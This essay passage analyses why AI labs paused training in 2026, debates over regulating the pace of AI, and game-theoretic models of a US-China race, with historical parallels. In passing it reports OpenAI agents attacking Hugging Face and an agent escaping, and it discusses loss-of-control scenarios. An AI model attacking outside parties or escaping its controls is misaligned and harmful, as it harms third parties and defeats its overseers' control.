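Six weeks is a large part of a typical lead among American companies, which Amodei says is rarely more than a few months. But losing six weeks would offset only a small part of Anthropic's recent speedup. METR's staff, who worked inside the company from 12 August to 29 October, estimated that its models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, though the figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. If the pace had doubled and all progress then stopped for six weeks,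 the average over a full year would still be 2 × 46/52, or about 1.8 times the old pace. In fact, some progress continued through smaller-scale research.

### Whether outsiders could tell

A company could also announce a pause it would have taken anyway. Commenting on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), one reader wondered whether Anthropic had finished pretraining some models and was moving on to their later training. Another replied that a fake pause would be so outrageous that an insider would expose it. Readers quoted by 刘 had raised the same doubt about OpenAI in August, suggesting that labs might blame safety for training runs that had gone badly.

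Anthropic's delay is somewhat easier to believe because the company also disclosed it to investors. In its prospectus of 26 October, Anthropic said it had recently chosen to delay pretraining a new model for "more than a month", mainly to make the model's weights harder to steal. The weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who obtains them can run it. A company can face legal penalties for a false statement in a prospectus, so Tech Trenches accepts that Anthropic did postpone something. But no outsider had seen the original date.

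Anthropic also announced an experimental rule for itself. For 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier, it won't use the model for research on making later models more capable. Safety work is exempt, and Anthropic decides what counts as safety work. Embedded evaluators could in principle check this, though Tech Trenches notes that Amodei doesn't say anyone will. Even METR's estimate of Anthropic's speed is hard for outsiders to assess, because the company redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

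### Why the companies slowed down

The legal position was the same in August as in June, so something else must explain why OpenAI paused when it did. A greater risk to the company itself fits the timing best. OpenAI paused in August after its agents attacked another company, and again in September after an agent escaped. A third incident could have brought lawsuits, lost customers and tighter regulation, whatever harm it did to others.

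Amodei stressed that Anthropic's November delay did not follow an incident, but it too protected the company. If a rival or a foreign government had stolen the weights of its next model, Anthropic would have lost much of the money it spent building the model. A company would want to prevent that even if it cared only about profit.

This would also help explain why the pauses were short. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each week of a pause costs a company 10. The first week's security work saves the company 16 in expected losses and everyone else 30, and each later week's work saves half as much as the previous week's.

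| Week of pause | Cost to the company | Saving to the company | Saving to everyone, including the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 16 | 46 |
| 2 | 10 | 8 | 23 |
| 3 | 10 | 4 | 11.5 |
| 4 | 10 | 2 | 5.75 |

The company pauses for one week, but it would pause for three if it counted everyone's losses. A serious incident raises the figures in the third column and so lengthens the pause, but it doesn't make the company count the harm to others.

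Staff pressure is another plausible cause. OpenAI's directors learned in November 2023 that a lab can do little if its employees are ready to leave. The July letter showed that many employees wanted a slower pace, and Siddiqui links Altman's change of tone to resignations and public warnings from former researchers. Amodei describes how this pressure can spread between companies. When new recruits tell him they joined because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He writes that after a few have done so, those companies "become much more interested" in the practice.

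If he is right, competition for staff can reward caution as well as speed, even without an authority. But he is describing his own company's influence. The letter also came in the same month as the attack, so we can't use the timing to separate their effects.

Political exposure explains the proposals of 30 November better than it explains the pause in August. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) notes that by late November control in Washington was about to shift and calls for restrictions on AI were growing. A company that expects new rules has reason to look careful and to suggest rules it could accept. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post found it suspicious that Anthropic's delay was due to end in January, when the new Congress would meet, but the timing may equally be a coincidence.

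### Stock listings and publicity

The most cynical explanation is that the companies were advertising. A company that calls its product dangerously powerful is also telling investors that it is powerful, and Anthropic was preparing to sell its shares when Amodei published his first essay. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that commercial incentives are driving a race to the bottom, but observes that Anthropic was winning that race and preparing to list. Tech Trenches argues that throughout 2026 the company issued its warnings soon before or after a product launch or a step in raising money.

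Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the second essay, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press report. The index provider MSCI was adding the shares to its global indexes at that day's close, which forced funds that track those indexes to buy. The rise is therefore weak evidence that investors were rewarding restraint, though it shows that they weren't alarmed by the delay.

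The order of events doesn't fit the advertising theory very well either. If Anthropic had delayed training to help sell its shares, it would have had good reason to publicize the delay before the sale. Instead, it listed the delay among the risks in its prospectus and warned that safety measures might slow its progress relative to competitors. Amodei wrote an essay about the delay only after the company had raised its money. He may have used the delay for publicity afterward, but that wouldn't explain why the company delayed training.

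OpenAI had a different commercial problem because it trailed Anthropic in revenue. Its revenue grew from $5.7 billion in the first quarter to $6.7 billion in the second, when Anthropic's exceeded $11.5 billion. 刘 reports that some OpenAI shareholders were disappointed and wanted the company to catch up. This makes the August pause look more costly, since a company under pressure to grow would normally want to train faster. But the pause could also have given OpenAI a respectable excuse for falling behind.

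### Two proposals for a common limit

The companies thought voluntary restraint was not enough. In his second essay, Amodei outlines a federal law with risk assessments, mandatory testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and a power to block models that pass certain capability levels without matching improvements in safety. The speed limit would work like Anthropic's 14-day rule but last 60 to 90 days, and an agency could extend it. In September he had argued that regulation was the most effective way to set the pace because it would cover companies "unwilling to cooperate voluntarily."

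One commenter on StanislavKrym's post defended Anthropic's refusal to stop alone. Suppose its leaders think rapid development has an 80% chance of going well if Anthropic does it, but only 60% if another company does. They would then expect stopping alone to lower the chance to 60%. Refusing to stop is sensible if they are right about being the more careful company. But if two companies each believe this about themselves, both will continue, even if both would prefer that neither did. A law could slow both without requiring either to trust the other's judgement.

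A few hours after Amodei's essay appeared, Altman and Brockman proposed that labs agree on limits to how far AI may surpass people. Developers would have to show that they had enough safeguards before passing each threshold, and the limits could loosen as safety methods improved. They wrote that companies could then keep developing AI without putting the more careful ones at a disadvantage. They complained that OpenAI had to decide for itself whether to pause without knowing whether other labs applied similar standards, a problem that comes as much from missing information as from a missing law.

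They suggested basing the limits partly on perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text. It is calculated as

exp(−average log of the probability given to each next word).

If a model gives every correct next word a probability of 1 in 20, its perplexity is 20. Better models have lower perplexity. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI published its own perplexity scores to encourage a common measure, but that outsiders can't verify them because they come from the company's internal code. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, conceded that the scores are hard to compare between labs and don't reflect improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. A company could therefore stay within a perplexity limit while its systems became more capable in other ways.

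OpenAI's proposal was also less complete than Amodei's. Constantin points out that Altman and Brockman didn't specify the first limit, who would check compliance or what would happen to a lab that broke the rules. Until someone settles those questions, the proposal has the same weakness as the pledges that OpenAI and Anthropic had already dropped.

### The White House's refusal

President Trump could have asked Congress for such limits but rejected a slowdown. "Whoever wins AI wins," he said in September, as quoted in Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. On 29 September he and the heads of six companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It provides for internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board, the Associated Press and Forbes reported. The accord is voluntary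 and sets no limit on pace, so Gan doesn't expect it to slow the race.

The accord may still be useful as a source of information. Amodei saw its provisions as similar to his own first step, and outside examiners could help companies believe one another. But the examiners would need to report on the pace of development as well as safety procedures, and a company that disliked their findings could ignore them.

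Trump's reason for refusing was that if slowing American companies only let Chinese ones catch up, a domestic limit might make the United States weaker without making the world safer. Amodei accepts part of this argument, which is one reason he opposes a complete stop. He and Trump disagree about whether the United States has a large enough lead to give up some of it for safety.

### Antitrust law

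Without a law governing the pace of AI development, the companies could try to agree on a pace among themselves. But American antitrust law forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and a promise to delay better products could count as such an agreement. A good motive may not make it legal. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended their ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court refused to accept that competition itself could be unreasonable.

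Miller reports that Amodei asked for an antitrust waiver so that rival labs could discuss joint limits on pace. In the essay, he wrote more generally that some kinds of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need government support. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) dismisses the call for an exemption as "a ruse" and argues that companies can hold properly structured safety talks in the meantime.

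Antitrust law didn't block anything the companies did in 2026. Each could pause by itself, admit evaluators, publish its methods and ask Congress for a law. Rivals may also slow down independently after seeing each other do so, which is all that pacing requires in Fudenberg and Koh's model. But an explicit agreement, in which each company promises to slow down because the others have promised too, risks violating the law, and it may be the only kind of slowdown that works where companies distrust one another.

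An exemption would carry its own danger. A safety pact and a cartel give companies the same incentives, since every member gains if all of them hold back and each would gain more by cheating. But a cartel makes customers pay more for less, whereas a safety pact protects people from accidents. An agreement to release fewer models could do both, and the companies would have an interest in exaggerating the safety benefit.

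It is only partly true that the companies have no authority over them. The federal government had enough power over all of them to discourage a private agreement on pace, but it would not impose a public limit instead.

### The charge of regulatory capture

Critics also suspect that the companies' requests for regulation are attempts at regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes the rules that govern it for its own benefit. David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of this in October 2025, claiming that the company used fear to win regulation that suited it. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* makes this case against the September essay, arguing that a company as rich as Anthropic can afford evaluators and government tests, but a new competitor might not survive the same costs. The magazine adds that Anthropic is paying Accenture, one of its evaluators,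 $1 billion over five years, which calls Accenture's independence into question.

Anthropic's lobbying gives the critics some support. In October, Politico reported on a draft bill the company had been promoting in Congress. According to Tech Trenches, the bill would have let only the Commerce Department ask a judge to halt a model, and only if there was an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 people killed or seriously injured. It would also have overridden some state rules on AI safety. An Anthropic official then said the company would revise that part, and by the end of November Amodei was arguing that states should mostly be free to go further than federal law. Either the criticism changed the company's position or its public proposals were stricter than its private ones.

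The 60-to-90-day wait is harder to explain as regulatory capture. It would apply only to models that advance the frontier, so the leading companies would have to wait while those behind them could keep going until they caught up. A leader that wanted only to protect its position would be unlikely to choose the wait without other rules. The cost of tests and evaluators is more likely to keep newcomers out, and Congress could reduce that effect by having the government pay it or by exempting developers well behind the frontier.

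A common rule could be good even if the companies would profit from it, as both developers in a prisoner's dilemma would, but their support is poor evidence about whether the public would gain. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, also objects, in a quote carried by Freedom Bunker, that Amodei devotes pages to controlling AI and none to controlling the officials who could shut it down. Karpf is more worried about leaving those decisions with Amodei, which is much what would happen if the industry set its own pace.

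## The race between the United States and China

The American government could limit how fast every AI company in the country develops AI, but nobody could do this for both the United States and China. President Trump relied on this argument in September 2026 when he refused a domestic slowdown. If the lack of an authority can cause a race by itself, it should do so here. But theorists who assume these two countries have no authority above them disagree about whether either would gain by racing, and China's published plans suggest that it may be competing for something else.

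### A race that could end in any round

Abraham and colleagues designed the opening section's two-player model to represent countries. A country receives a reward A for building AGI first, or a smaller reward B for adopting a rival's AGI. The game is a prisoner's dilemma when the gain from accelerating, which grows with the gap between A and B, exceeds the shared loss from accelerating. Otherwise, mutual restraint is also an equilibrium.

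In a second version, the countries choose whether to race or pace in every round until AGI arrives, and earn income from ordinary AI in the meantime. Suppose each earns 1 per round if both pace and 0.5 if both race, because racing diverts money from useful products. A country that races alone earns 1.5. The other values are the same as in the earlier prisoner's dilemma, with 10 for first place, 2 for second and a shared cost of 1. Each country threatens to race permanently if its rival ever races. The model's formulas then give these values for one country.

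| Chance that AGI arrives in each round | Keeping to the agreement | Breaking it first |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 15.0 | 10.6 |
| 50% | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| 60% | 6.7 | 6.9 |

The threat of punishment can hold an agreement together while AGI seems far off, because a country that breaks the agreement loses many rounds of good income. It no longer deters a country when AGI is likely to arrive before the punishment does much harm. Two governments could therefore keep an agreement for years and then abandon it once they thought AGI was close, even though neither the prize nor the danger had changed.

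The model also assumes that both governments agree about the danger. If Washington puts the shared cost at 1 and Beijing puts it at 3, Washington will race whatever Beijing does, and Beijing will then do better by racing too. Abraham and colleagues therefore think cooperation has to start from a shared assessment of the risk.

### What winning alone is worth

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) starts from the beliefs of people who want the United States to race to build artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI far better than humans at nearly all mental tasks. These people expect ASI to give the first country that builds it a decisive military advantage. They also assume that governments understand this and care most about survival.

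Katzke and Futerman argue that these beliefs are strong reasons not to race. If ASI could disable a nuclear deterrent, a rival would have reason to attack the project before it was finished, perhaps with cyberattacks or a limited strike on data centres. An ASI able to defeat a superpower's armed forces could also defeat the country that built it, if that country lost control of it. If the builders kept control, the few people in charge could use it to overpower the courts, the legislature and everyone else in their country.

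The table compares their illustrative payoffs with those of the earlier prisoner's dilemma. The two scales are arbitrary, so only the order within each column matters.

| Outcome for one country | Prisoner's dilemma | Katzke and Futerman |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 6 | 10 |
| It races alone | 7 | 2 |
| Both race | 5 | 1 |
| It holds back alone | 3 | 0 |

The two columns differ in the value of racing alone, which is the best outcome in the first and far worse than mutual restraint in the second. The other outcomes are in the same order in both. Katzke and Futerman call their version a trust dilemma, another name for the stag hunt.

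Their argument is strong against anyone who holds that ASI will be powerful enough to rule the world but safe enough to build in a hurry. It is weaker on the size of the danger. If a safe victory is worth as much as mutual restraint, and a disaster is worth 0, then a payoff of 2 for racing alone implies an 80% chance of disaster. They say their analysis would hold even if states only mildly preferred restraint. The type of game would indeed stay the same, but cooperation would be much more fragile.

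The danger to democracy may also matter less to the people who make the decision. A president or party leader who expected to control the ASI might not see a concentration of power as a drawback.

### Whether defeat is as bad as extinction

In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) calculate how bad a disaster must be before self-interest favours a pause. They value winning safely at 1, losing safely in a winner-take-all contest at 0, and a disaster at −C. The chance of disaster is 15% if the winner raced and zero if it paused to make its system safe. Racing helps a country only against a rival that pauses.

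The table applies their formulas to two equally capable countries.

| Assumptions | Only racing is stable if C is below | Each pauses, whatever its rival does, if C is above |
|---|---|---|
| Winner takes all; racing alone wins 82% of the time | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Winner takes all; racing alone wins 68% of the time | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| Losing safely is worth 0.3; racing alone wins 82% of the time | 0.8 | 5.9 |

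Between the two thresholds, the countries are in a stag hunt. The second row represents greater uncertainty about the technology, which makes cutting corners less likely to decide who wins.

C measures how much worse a disaster is than defeat, so a government can fall below these thresholds even if, like most people, it considers human extinction much more than 1.6 times as bad as victory is good. A government that regards defeat as no better than extinction has a C of 0 and will race in every row above. By the same formulas, it would join a mutual pause in the winner-take-all case of the first row only if racing carried about a 50% chance of disaster. Katzke and Futerman assume this kind of government, and they can still expect restraint because they think winning is so dangerous. Roussel and colleagues can expect restraint at a much lower level of danger, as long as governments fear extinction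 more than defeat.

A pause in the model is also milder than a ban, because the countries stop to make their systems safe and one of them still wins in the end. The results therefore apply more to delaying ASI than to giving it up for good.

Roussel and colleagues think governments increasingly see losing control of AI as damaging. Most of their evidence comes from Western experts, American polls and government activity in 2023 and 2024, including President Biden's executive order on AI safety. Trump revoked that order on his first day back in office. In *The Selfish Moratorium*, a shorter account of the argument, the team says that whether the conditions for a pause exist now is a separate question.

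### China's plans and China's companies

In all these models, both countries compete for the same prize, but China's published plans mostly describe a different one. In 2017 its State Council set the goal of making the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. Its "AI Plus" policy of August 2025 set targets of more than 70% adoption of AI agents and smart devices by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. China could meet those adoption targets without building the most capable model.

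Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher on AI risk, concludes in *The Wire China* that China "does not appear to be racing towards AGI." He contrasts its long-term development goals with Silicon Valley's pursuit of superintelligence. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) agree that China isn't obviously trying to reach superintelligence first, "at any rate in public". They add that neither China nor the United States has imposed the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race.

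China's handling of foreign chips supports this reading. In September 2025 the Financial Times reported that China's internet regulator had told large technology companies to stop buying a chip that Nvidia, the leading American designer of AI chips, had made for the Chinese market. A government trying to build AGI as soon as possible would probably take every useful chip it could get. China seems to have put its own chip industry first, although a government that expected a long race might do the same.

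Some Chinese companies are more ambitious than the state. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the AI company DeepSeek, said in 2024 that its goal was AGI and that its main obstacle was the American ban on advanced chips, not a lack of money. Eddie Wu, the chief executive of Alibaba, has announced a roadmap to superintelligence, backed by a planned investment of more than $53 billion in cloud computing and AI over three years. Critics of a moratorium cite this as proof that China would not stop. By comparison, Microsoft alone expected to spend about $80 billion on AI data centres in the year to June 2025.

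In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a model that works through problems step by step. Anyone could download it, and in DeepSeek's own tests it roughly matched o1, which OpenAI had released in full the month before. A week later Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value in a day, and Trump called R1 a "wake-up call". *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) reports that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems had shrunk from 9% to 2% in thirteen months.

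The gap has not closed since then. According to SiliconANGLE, Xiaomi said in September 2026 that its newest open model scored 46.3 on an index compiled by the testing company Artificial Analysis. Anthropic's best model scored 58 on the same index. Several Chinese companies are following the American leaders closely, and at least two say they want to reach the same goal.

China would presumably want AI in its factories and phones even if American development stopped, so most of its official programme looks like ordinary competition rather than racing. DeepSeek and Alibaba may be racing, but they compete with each other as well as with American companies, and the Chinese government could restrain both.

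### Export controls as a cause of racing

In September 2022 Jake Sullivan, then the American national security adviser, said that the United States had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" in technologies such as advanced chips. Three weeks later, almost two months before ChatGPT launched, the government restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and the machines for making them.

The controls can make it harder for a rival to race but give it more reason to. Suppose they widen the American lead until the United States would win 88% of the time if both countries paused. Under Roussel and colleagues' formulas and the first row's other assumptions, the United States would then join a mutual pause even if it considered disaster no worse than defeat. But China would join only if C were above 3.6, compared with 1.6 when the two countries were level. A country that is far behind has little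 chance of winning if it is careful, so it gains more by taking risks.

The controls are also meant to limit what a country gains by coming second. In the model of Abraham and colleagues, a country that can copy its rival's technology loses less by coming second, which weakens the case for haste. If chip controls prevent copying or large-scale use, they widen the gap between A and B and strengthen the case for haste.

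The record doesn't show how large these effects have been. In 2024 China put 344 billion yuan, about $47 billion, into the third phase of its national chip fund, and the controls probably made that investment seem more urgent. But the fund began in 2014, so China wanted its own chips well before the 2022 controls. The controls may also have slowed Chinese developers a great deal, as Liang's complaint suggests. A developer without enough chips can't race, however much it wants to, and the formulas don't account for this.

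American policy has not been consistent either. The Trump administration's July 2025 action plan was titled "Winning the Race". Foreign Affairs' *The Myth of the AI Race* describes the plan as treating AI like the space race or the nuclear build-up, with one finish line and one winner. The plan called for tighter enforcement of chip controls, but in December 2025 Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell China its H200, a much more powerful chip than the rules had allowed. Rendall and colleagues take this as a sign that the government has not always behaved as if it were racing. It may instead have wanted the world, including China, to depend on American technology. Ó hÉigeartaigh thinks this goal has mattered more to the administration than AGI.

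### How much of the race is talk

Rendall and colleagues quote Ó hÉigeartaigh, who writes that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors".

Companies have an obvious motive for promoting the idea of a race with China, since they escape rules they don't want if officials believe it. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes technology firms making the case in newspaper advertisements, white papers and congressional hearings. Abiri recounts that in March 2025 OpenAI told the government that China's Communist Party was determined to overtake the United States by 2030. That year the House of Representatives also passed a ten-year ban on state AI laws, which Congress never enacted. Supporters of the ban warned that China would win without it.

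The timing supports this argument, because a close Chinese rival can't have started the American companies' race. OpenAI, Google and Microsoft were rushing out chatbots in the winter of 2022 to 2023, about two years before R1. But the Transformer article draws on a paper its writer co-wrote with Ó hÉigeartaigh, so the two should not count as independent sources. *Analysing the US-China “AI Cold War” Narrative* puts more weight on officials and policy commentators, who see AI as vital to national security and ideological competition. A claim can also still be true when it serves a company's interests.

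The strongest argument that the race is real holds even if China isn't rushing to build superintelligence. Better general-purpose AI helps with cyberattacks, intelligence and weapons design, so each country's progress threatens the other even if both only want to be safe and rich. Chinese companies are close enough to American ones to take advantage of an American pause. In April 2025, Xi Jinping told the Communist Party's leadership to mobilise the whole nation's resources for self-reliance in AI. Beijing would also have little reason to disclose an AGI project, and American newspapers reported in 2025 that it was restricting foreign travel by leading AI researchers. A working paper from the Hoover Institution (2026) describes the rivalry between the superpowers as a race that is barely under control.

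A government's mistaken belief that its rival is racing can start a race. Rendall and colleagues warn that if Washington speeds up because it thinks Beijing is racing, it gives Beijing a new reason to race. This is Jervis's security dilemma, and the evidence each government has about the other now includes the speeches and export controls.

Both governments may be overestimating what first place is worth. An essay in Lawfare argues that military AI has no finish line, and that AI knowledge leaks so quickly that a leader often speeds up its rivals. A commentary from the Lowy Institute doubts that an American lead would last unless it were immediately decisive, since the United States could not keep its monopoly on the atomic bomb. If they are right, neither country would gain much by racing while the other held back. The two would then be in a stag hunt, where each does best to hold back if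 the other does, and not a prisoner's dilemma. But if they believed that winning was worth much more, they would still act as if they were in a prisoner's dilemma.

### The German bomb and the missile gap

If false beliefs cause a race, better information should end it. Two earlier cases suggest that it may not.

The United States began its atomic bomb project largely because scientists feared that Germany would build one first. In November 1944 the physicist Samuel Goudsmit, working for an American intelligence mission called Alsos, read captured papers in Strasbourg and concluded that Germany was nowhere near having a bomb. The American project continued at full speed, and the United States tested a bomb in July 1945, more than two months after Germany surrendered.

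The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the atomic bomb project at Los Alamos in December 1944 because the German threat had gone. In *Leaving the Bomb Project* (1985), he recalled that many of his colleagues stayed to find out whether their calculations were right. Some thought the bomb would save American lives in the war against Japan, and others feared for their careers. He also recalled General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, saying in March 1944 that its real purpose was to subdue the Soviet Union.

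Rotblat was writing forty years later, but the war with Japan alone gave the government a strong reason to finish. Strictly speaking, the race with Germany was over by the end of 1944, since the Americans no longer had a German bomb to beat. The work went on because they had other uses for the weapon. An American AGI project that began in fear of China might continue for profit, military power or curiosity after the fear had gone.

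In the late 1950s, Americans feared that the Soviet Union was ahead in missiles, a supposed lead known as the missile gap. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev had boasted of producing missiles like sausages, the kind of bluff that Fearon's theory predicts. Satellite photographs had exposed the bluff by September 1961, but the United States continued its build-up until 1967, when its force of long-range land-based missiles passed 1,000.

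Robert McNamara, who was defence secretary throughout, explained the build-up in a 1967 speech. He said that the Soviet Union had few missiles in 1961 but could have built many, and the United States had to prepare for that possibility. With better information about Soviet plans, he said, it would not have needed so large an arsenal. Domestic politics mattered too. In the journalist David Halberstam's account, *The Best and the Brightest* (1972), McNamara tells President Kennedy that 950 missiles is the smallest number he can take to Congress without getting murdered.

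McNamara was defending his own record, but his distinction is useful. The satellites corrected a mistake about what the Soviet Union had, but they couldn't show what it would build next. Because missiles take years to build, the Americans based their own orders on a guess about the future. Washington would face the same difficulty even with good evidence that China is not racing today, particularly if China could start racing with data centres that already exist.

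Correcting one side's mistake can also alarm the other. In October 1961 an American official, Roswell Gilpatric, announced that the United States was far ahead of the Soviet Union in nuclear weapons. The Soviet leadership then knew its bluff had failed, and the following year it put missiles in Cuba, partly to make up for its weakness.

### The dialogue of September 2026

After a summit between Trump and Xi, the United States announced on 25 September 2026 that the two countries would set up a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", Axios reported. China's statement the next day called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to The Express Tribune. The different names fit the evidence that superintelligence matters less to Beijing's plans than to Washington's arguments, though they may only reflect diplomatic style.

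By early October the governments had agreed only on procedural steps, which were the channel for reporting accidents and another exchange by November. The channel could still be valuable. If a swarm of American agents attacked a Chinese company as OpenAI's attacked Hugging Face, Beijing would need to know quickly that nobody had ordered the attack. But the channel doesn't limit how fast either country develops AI, so there would be no limit for inspectors to check.

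The two countries had reached one substantive understanding on AI before, in November 2024, when Biden and Xi affirmed that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither side could easily check whether the other was complying, but they had little to gain by breaking it. A limit on AI development would be harder to keep, because a country might gain a great deal by cheating.

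### How sure each side would have to be

How good verification must be depends on the payoffs. Katzke and Futerman argue that it could be far from perfect. They are right given their table of payoffs, under which a country should hold back if it sees more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will too. Some other payoffs would require better verification.

| Payoffs | Chance of the rival's restraint needed to justify holding back |
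|---|---|
| Katzke and Futerman's table | More than 11% |
| The opening section's stag hunt | More than 67% |
| Katzke and Futerman's example of a 10% risk | More than 90% |
| The opening section's prisoner's dilemma | No chance is high enough |

The third row comes from a case in *The Manhattan Trap*. An American government sees a 10% chance of losing control if it builds ASI, and a 20% chance that China will build it if America doesn't. It considers a Chinese victory as bad as losing control, so it builds. It would hold back only if it were more than 90% sure that China would too. Katzke and Futerman use the case to show why a state might knowingly risk human survival, but it also shows that verification might have to make each side more than 90% sure of the other's restraint.

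Katzke and Futerman draw on research by Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare because monitoring good enough to prove compliance often reveals military secrets. The problem is worst when a technology is used throughout the economy and its military and civilian uses look alike. Katzke and Futerman accept that this rules out arms control for AI in general. They are more hopeful about ASI, because building it would require enormous data centres that satellites can see, and because it doesn't exist yet and so isn't part of the economy. Whistleblowers, outside auditors and monitoring devices on chips could add to the satellite evidence.

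Their hope depends on being able to tell an ASI project from ordinary business. In 2026 the companies closest to ASI were training their most capable models as commercial products. Inspectors might therefore need to see what a company was training and how, the information it would least want a foreign government to have. Rendall and colleagues doubt that states would accept enough monitoring. They also expect better algorithms to eventually let developers build ASI on widely available hardware, which would leave much less that satellites could detect.

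## Scientists' moratoria of 1939 and 1974

In 1939 and 1974, scientists tried to restrain dangerous work across national borders through requests that nobody had the power to enforce. In 1939 a few physicists asked colleagues in the United States, Britain, France and Denmark not to publish new results on nuclear fission, and the plan collapsed within weeks. In 1974 eleven American biologists asked scientists everywhere to postpone certain genetic experiments, and as far as anyone knows they all did.

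### Szilard's plan for secrecy

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled the Nazis, learned in January 1939 that a uranium atom splits when a neutron hits it. If each splitting atom released more than one new neutron, those neutrons could split further atoms in a chain reaction, and someone might be able to build a bomb. In *Scientists with a secret* (1976), Weart uses letters, cables and interviews to reconstruct what Szilard did next.

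On 2 February Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot, whose team in Paris he believed was studying fission. He warned that physicists might have to stop publishing on the subject, and promised to cable if his colleagues in New York agreed on anything. Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, had answered the same suggestion with "Nuts!" Two days after Szilard's letter, Fermi wrote to Joliot that he was working on fission too, and didn't mention secrecy. Joliot received no cable, and in mid-March his team published its finding that fission releases neutrons.

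Fermi and Szilard's groups had just found the same thing. They sent their papers to the *Physical Review* on 16 March, the day after German troops invaded what was left of Czechoslovakia. Szilard and another Hungarian physicist, Edward Teller, then pressed Fermi to withhold the papers. Fermi disliked the idea but accepted the majority's view, and the journal agreed to delay publication.

At the end of March, Szilard's friend Victor Weisskopf cabled the plan to Paris. Physicists would send papers to journals as usual, so nobody would lose credit for a discovery, but the journals would delay printing them. Cooperating laboratories would exchange manuscripts privately. Szilard thought this would put pressure on anyone who stayed out, because the Americans could read Joliot's results while he couldn't read theirs.

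Many people agreed. Two prominent British physicists, Patrick Blackett and John Cockcroft, promised support, and the organisers expected the journal *Nature* and the Royal Society to cooperate. A group at the Carnegie Institution in Washington promised to withhold future papers, and the editor of the *Physical Review*, who handled nearly all important American physics papers, also joined. The Danish physicist Niels Bohr went along with the plan, although he doubted that fission could produce a devastating explosion or that secrecy would work.

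### Why Joliot's group published

Joliot cabled his final answer in early April: "Question studied my opinion is to publish now." One reason was his belief in open science. He and his colleagues also thought a bomb was many years away, if it was possible at all. Nuclear power seemed much closer, and they might have trouble raising money for it unless they published first. They also doubted that everyone would keep to an unprecedented pact that, as far as they knew, only two refugees on the edge of the Columbia group were promoting. Even if everyone did, they expected copies of the papers to reach Germany.

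They also thought the Americans had already broken the silence, because a news agency had wrongly reported that the Carnegie group had announced the French discovery first. Szilard explained by cable that the Carnegie physicists had seen a different and harmless effect, but Joliot didn't change his mind. Smyth, in *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes* (1945), the American government's account of the bomb project, blames a letter in the *Physical Review* instead. Weart's version is more convincing because the French named the news agency in their own cable.

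Joliot and Szilard had different incentives. Szilard thought publication might give Hitler a bomb, so he wanted to keep quiet even after the French had published once. Joliot saw little danger in publishing and much to gain, so it was the better choice for him whether or not the Americans kept quiet. A promise from Fermi or Bohr might have convinced him that others would comply, but not that the danger was serious.

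The Columbia physicists gave up on secrecy and released their papers. On 22 April *Nature* printed the French team's estimate that each fission releases three to four neutrons. The true figure is about 2.5, but the article persuaded many physicists that a chain reaction was possible. Scientists in Britain and Germany wrote to their governments, and official research began in both countries. The French gained the credit for publishing, but everyone at war with Germany shared the risk.

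### Voluntary censorship in 1940

After war broke out in September 1939, scientists in Britain, France and Germany stopped publishing on fission. Americans mostly kept publishing. In April 1940 an admiral told Szilard and his colleagues that they could impose whatever censorship they thought necessary, but that the government would do nothing.

Szilard had already withheld his own paper on how to build a reactor. Columbia's physics head, George Pegram, then asked Fermi to keep secret a measurement showing that carbon absorbs so few neutrons that a reactor could use it to slow them down. German scientists later got this measurement wrong and turned to a rare form of hydrogen, which they never had enough of. Louis Turner of Princeton held back a paper that pointed towards plutonium.

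One paper could still undo this. In June two Berkeley physicists published their discovery of the first step towards plutonium because they hadn't seen that it was connected with fission. Colleagues as far away as Britain protested. Gregory Breit, a physicist at Wisconsin, was by then asking journal editors to send doubtful papers to a committee of scientists before printing them. The committee would circulate sensitive papers privately and expected to publish them later with their original dates. The editors agreed, and within weeks the committee controlled all American publication on fission. Smyth says the arrangement was purely voluntary and scientists cooperated completely.

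Breit offered physicists much the same terms as Szilard had, so the terms alone can't explain why he succeeded. He had the backing of a National Research Council committee, and the war had also changed what physicists stood to lose. Ernest Lawrence of Berkeley told Breit that he would have opposed the plan six months earlier, but that "we are in many respects essentially on a war basis". Joliot's team was no longer a competitor either, because the war had stopped it from publishing.

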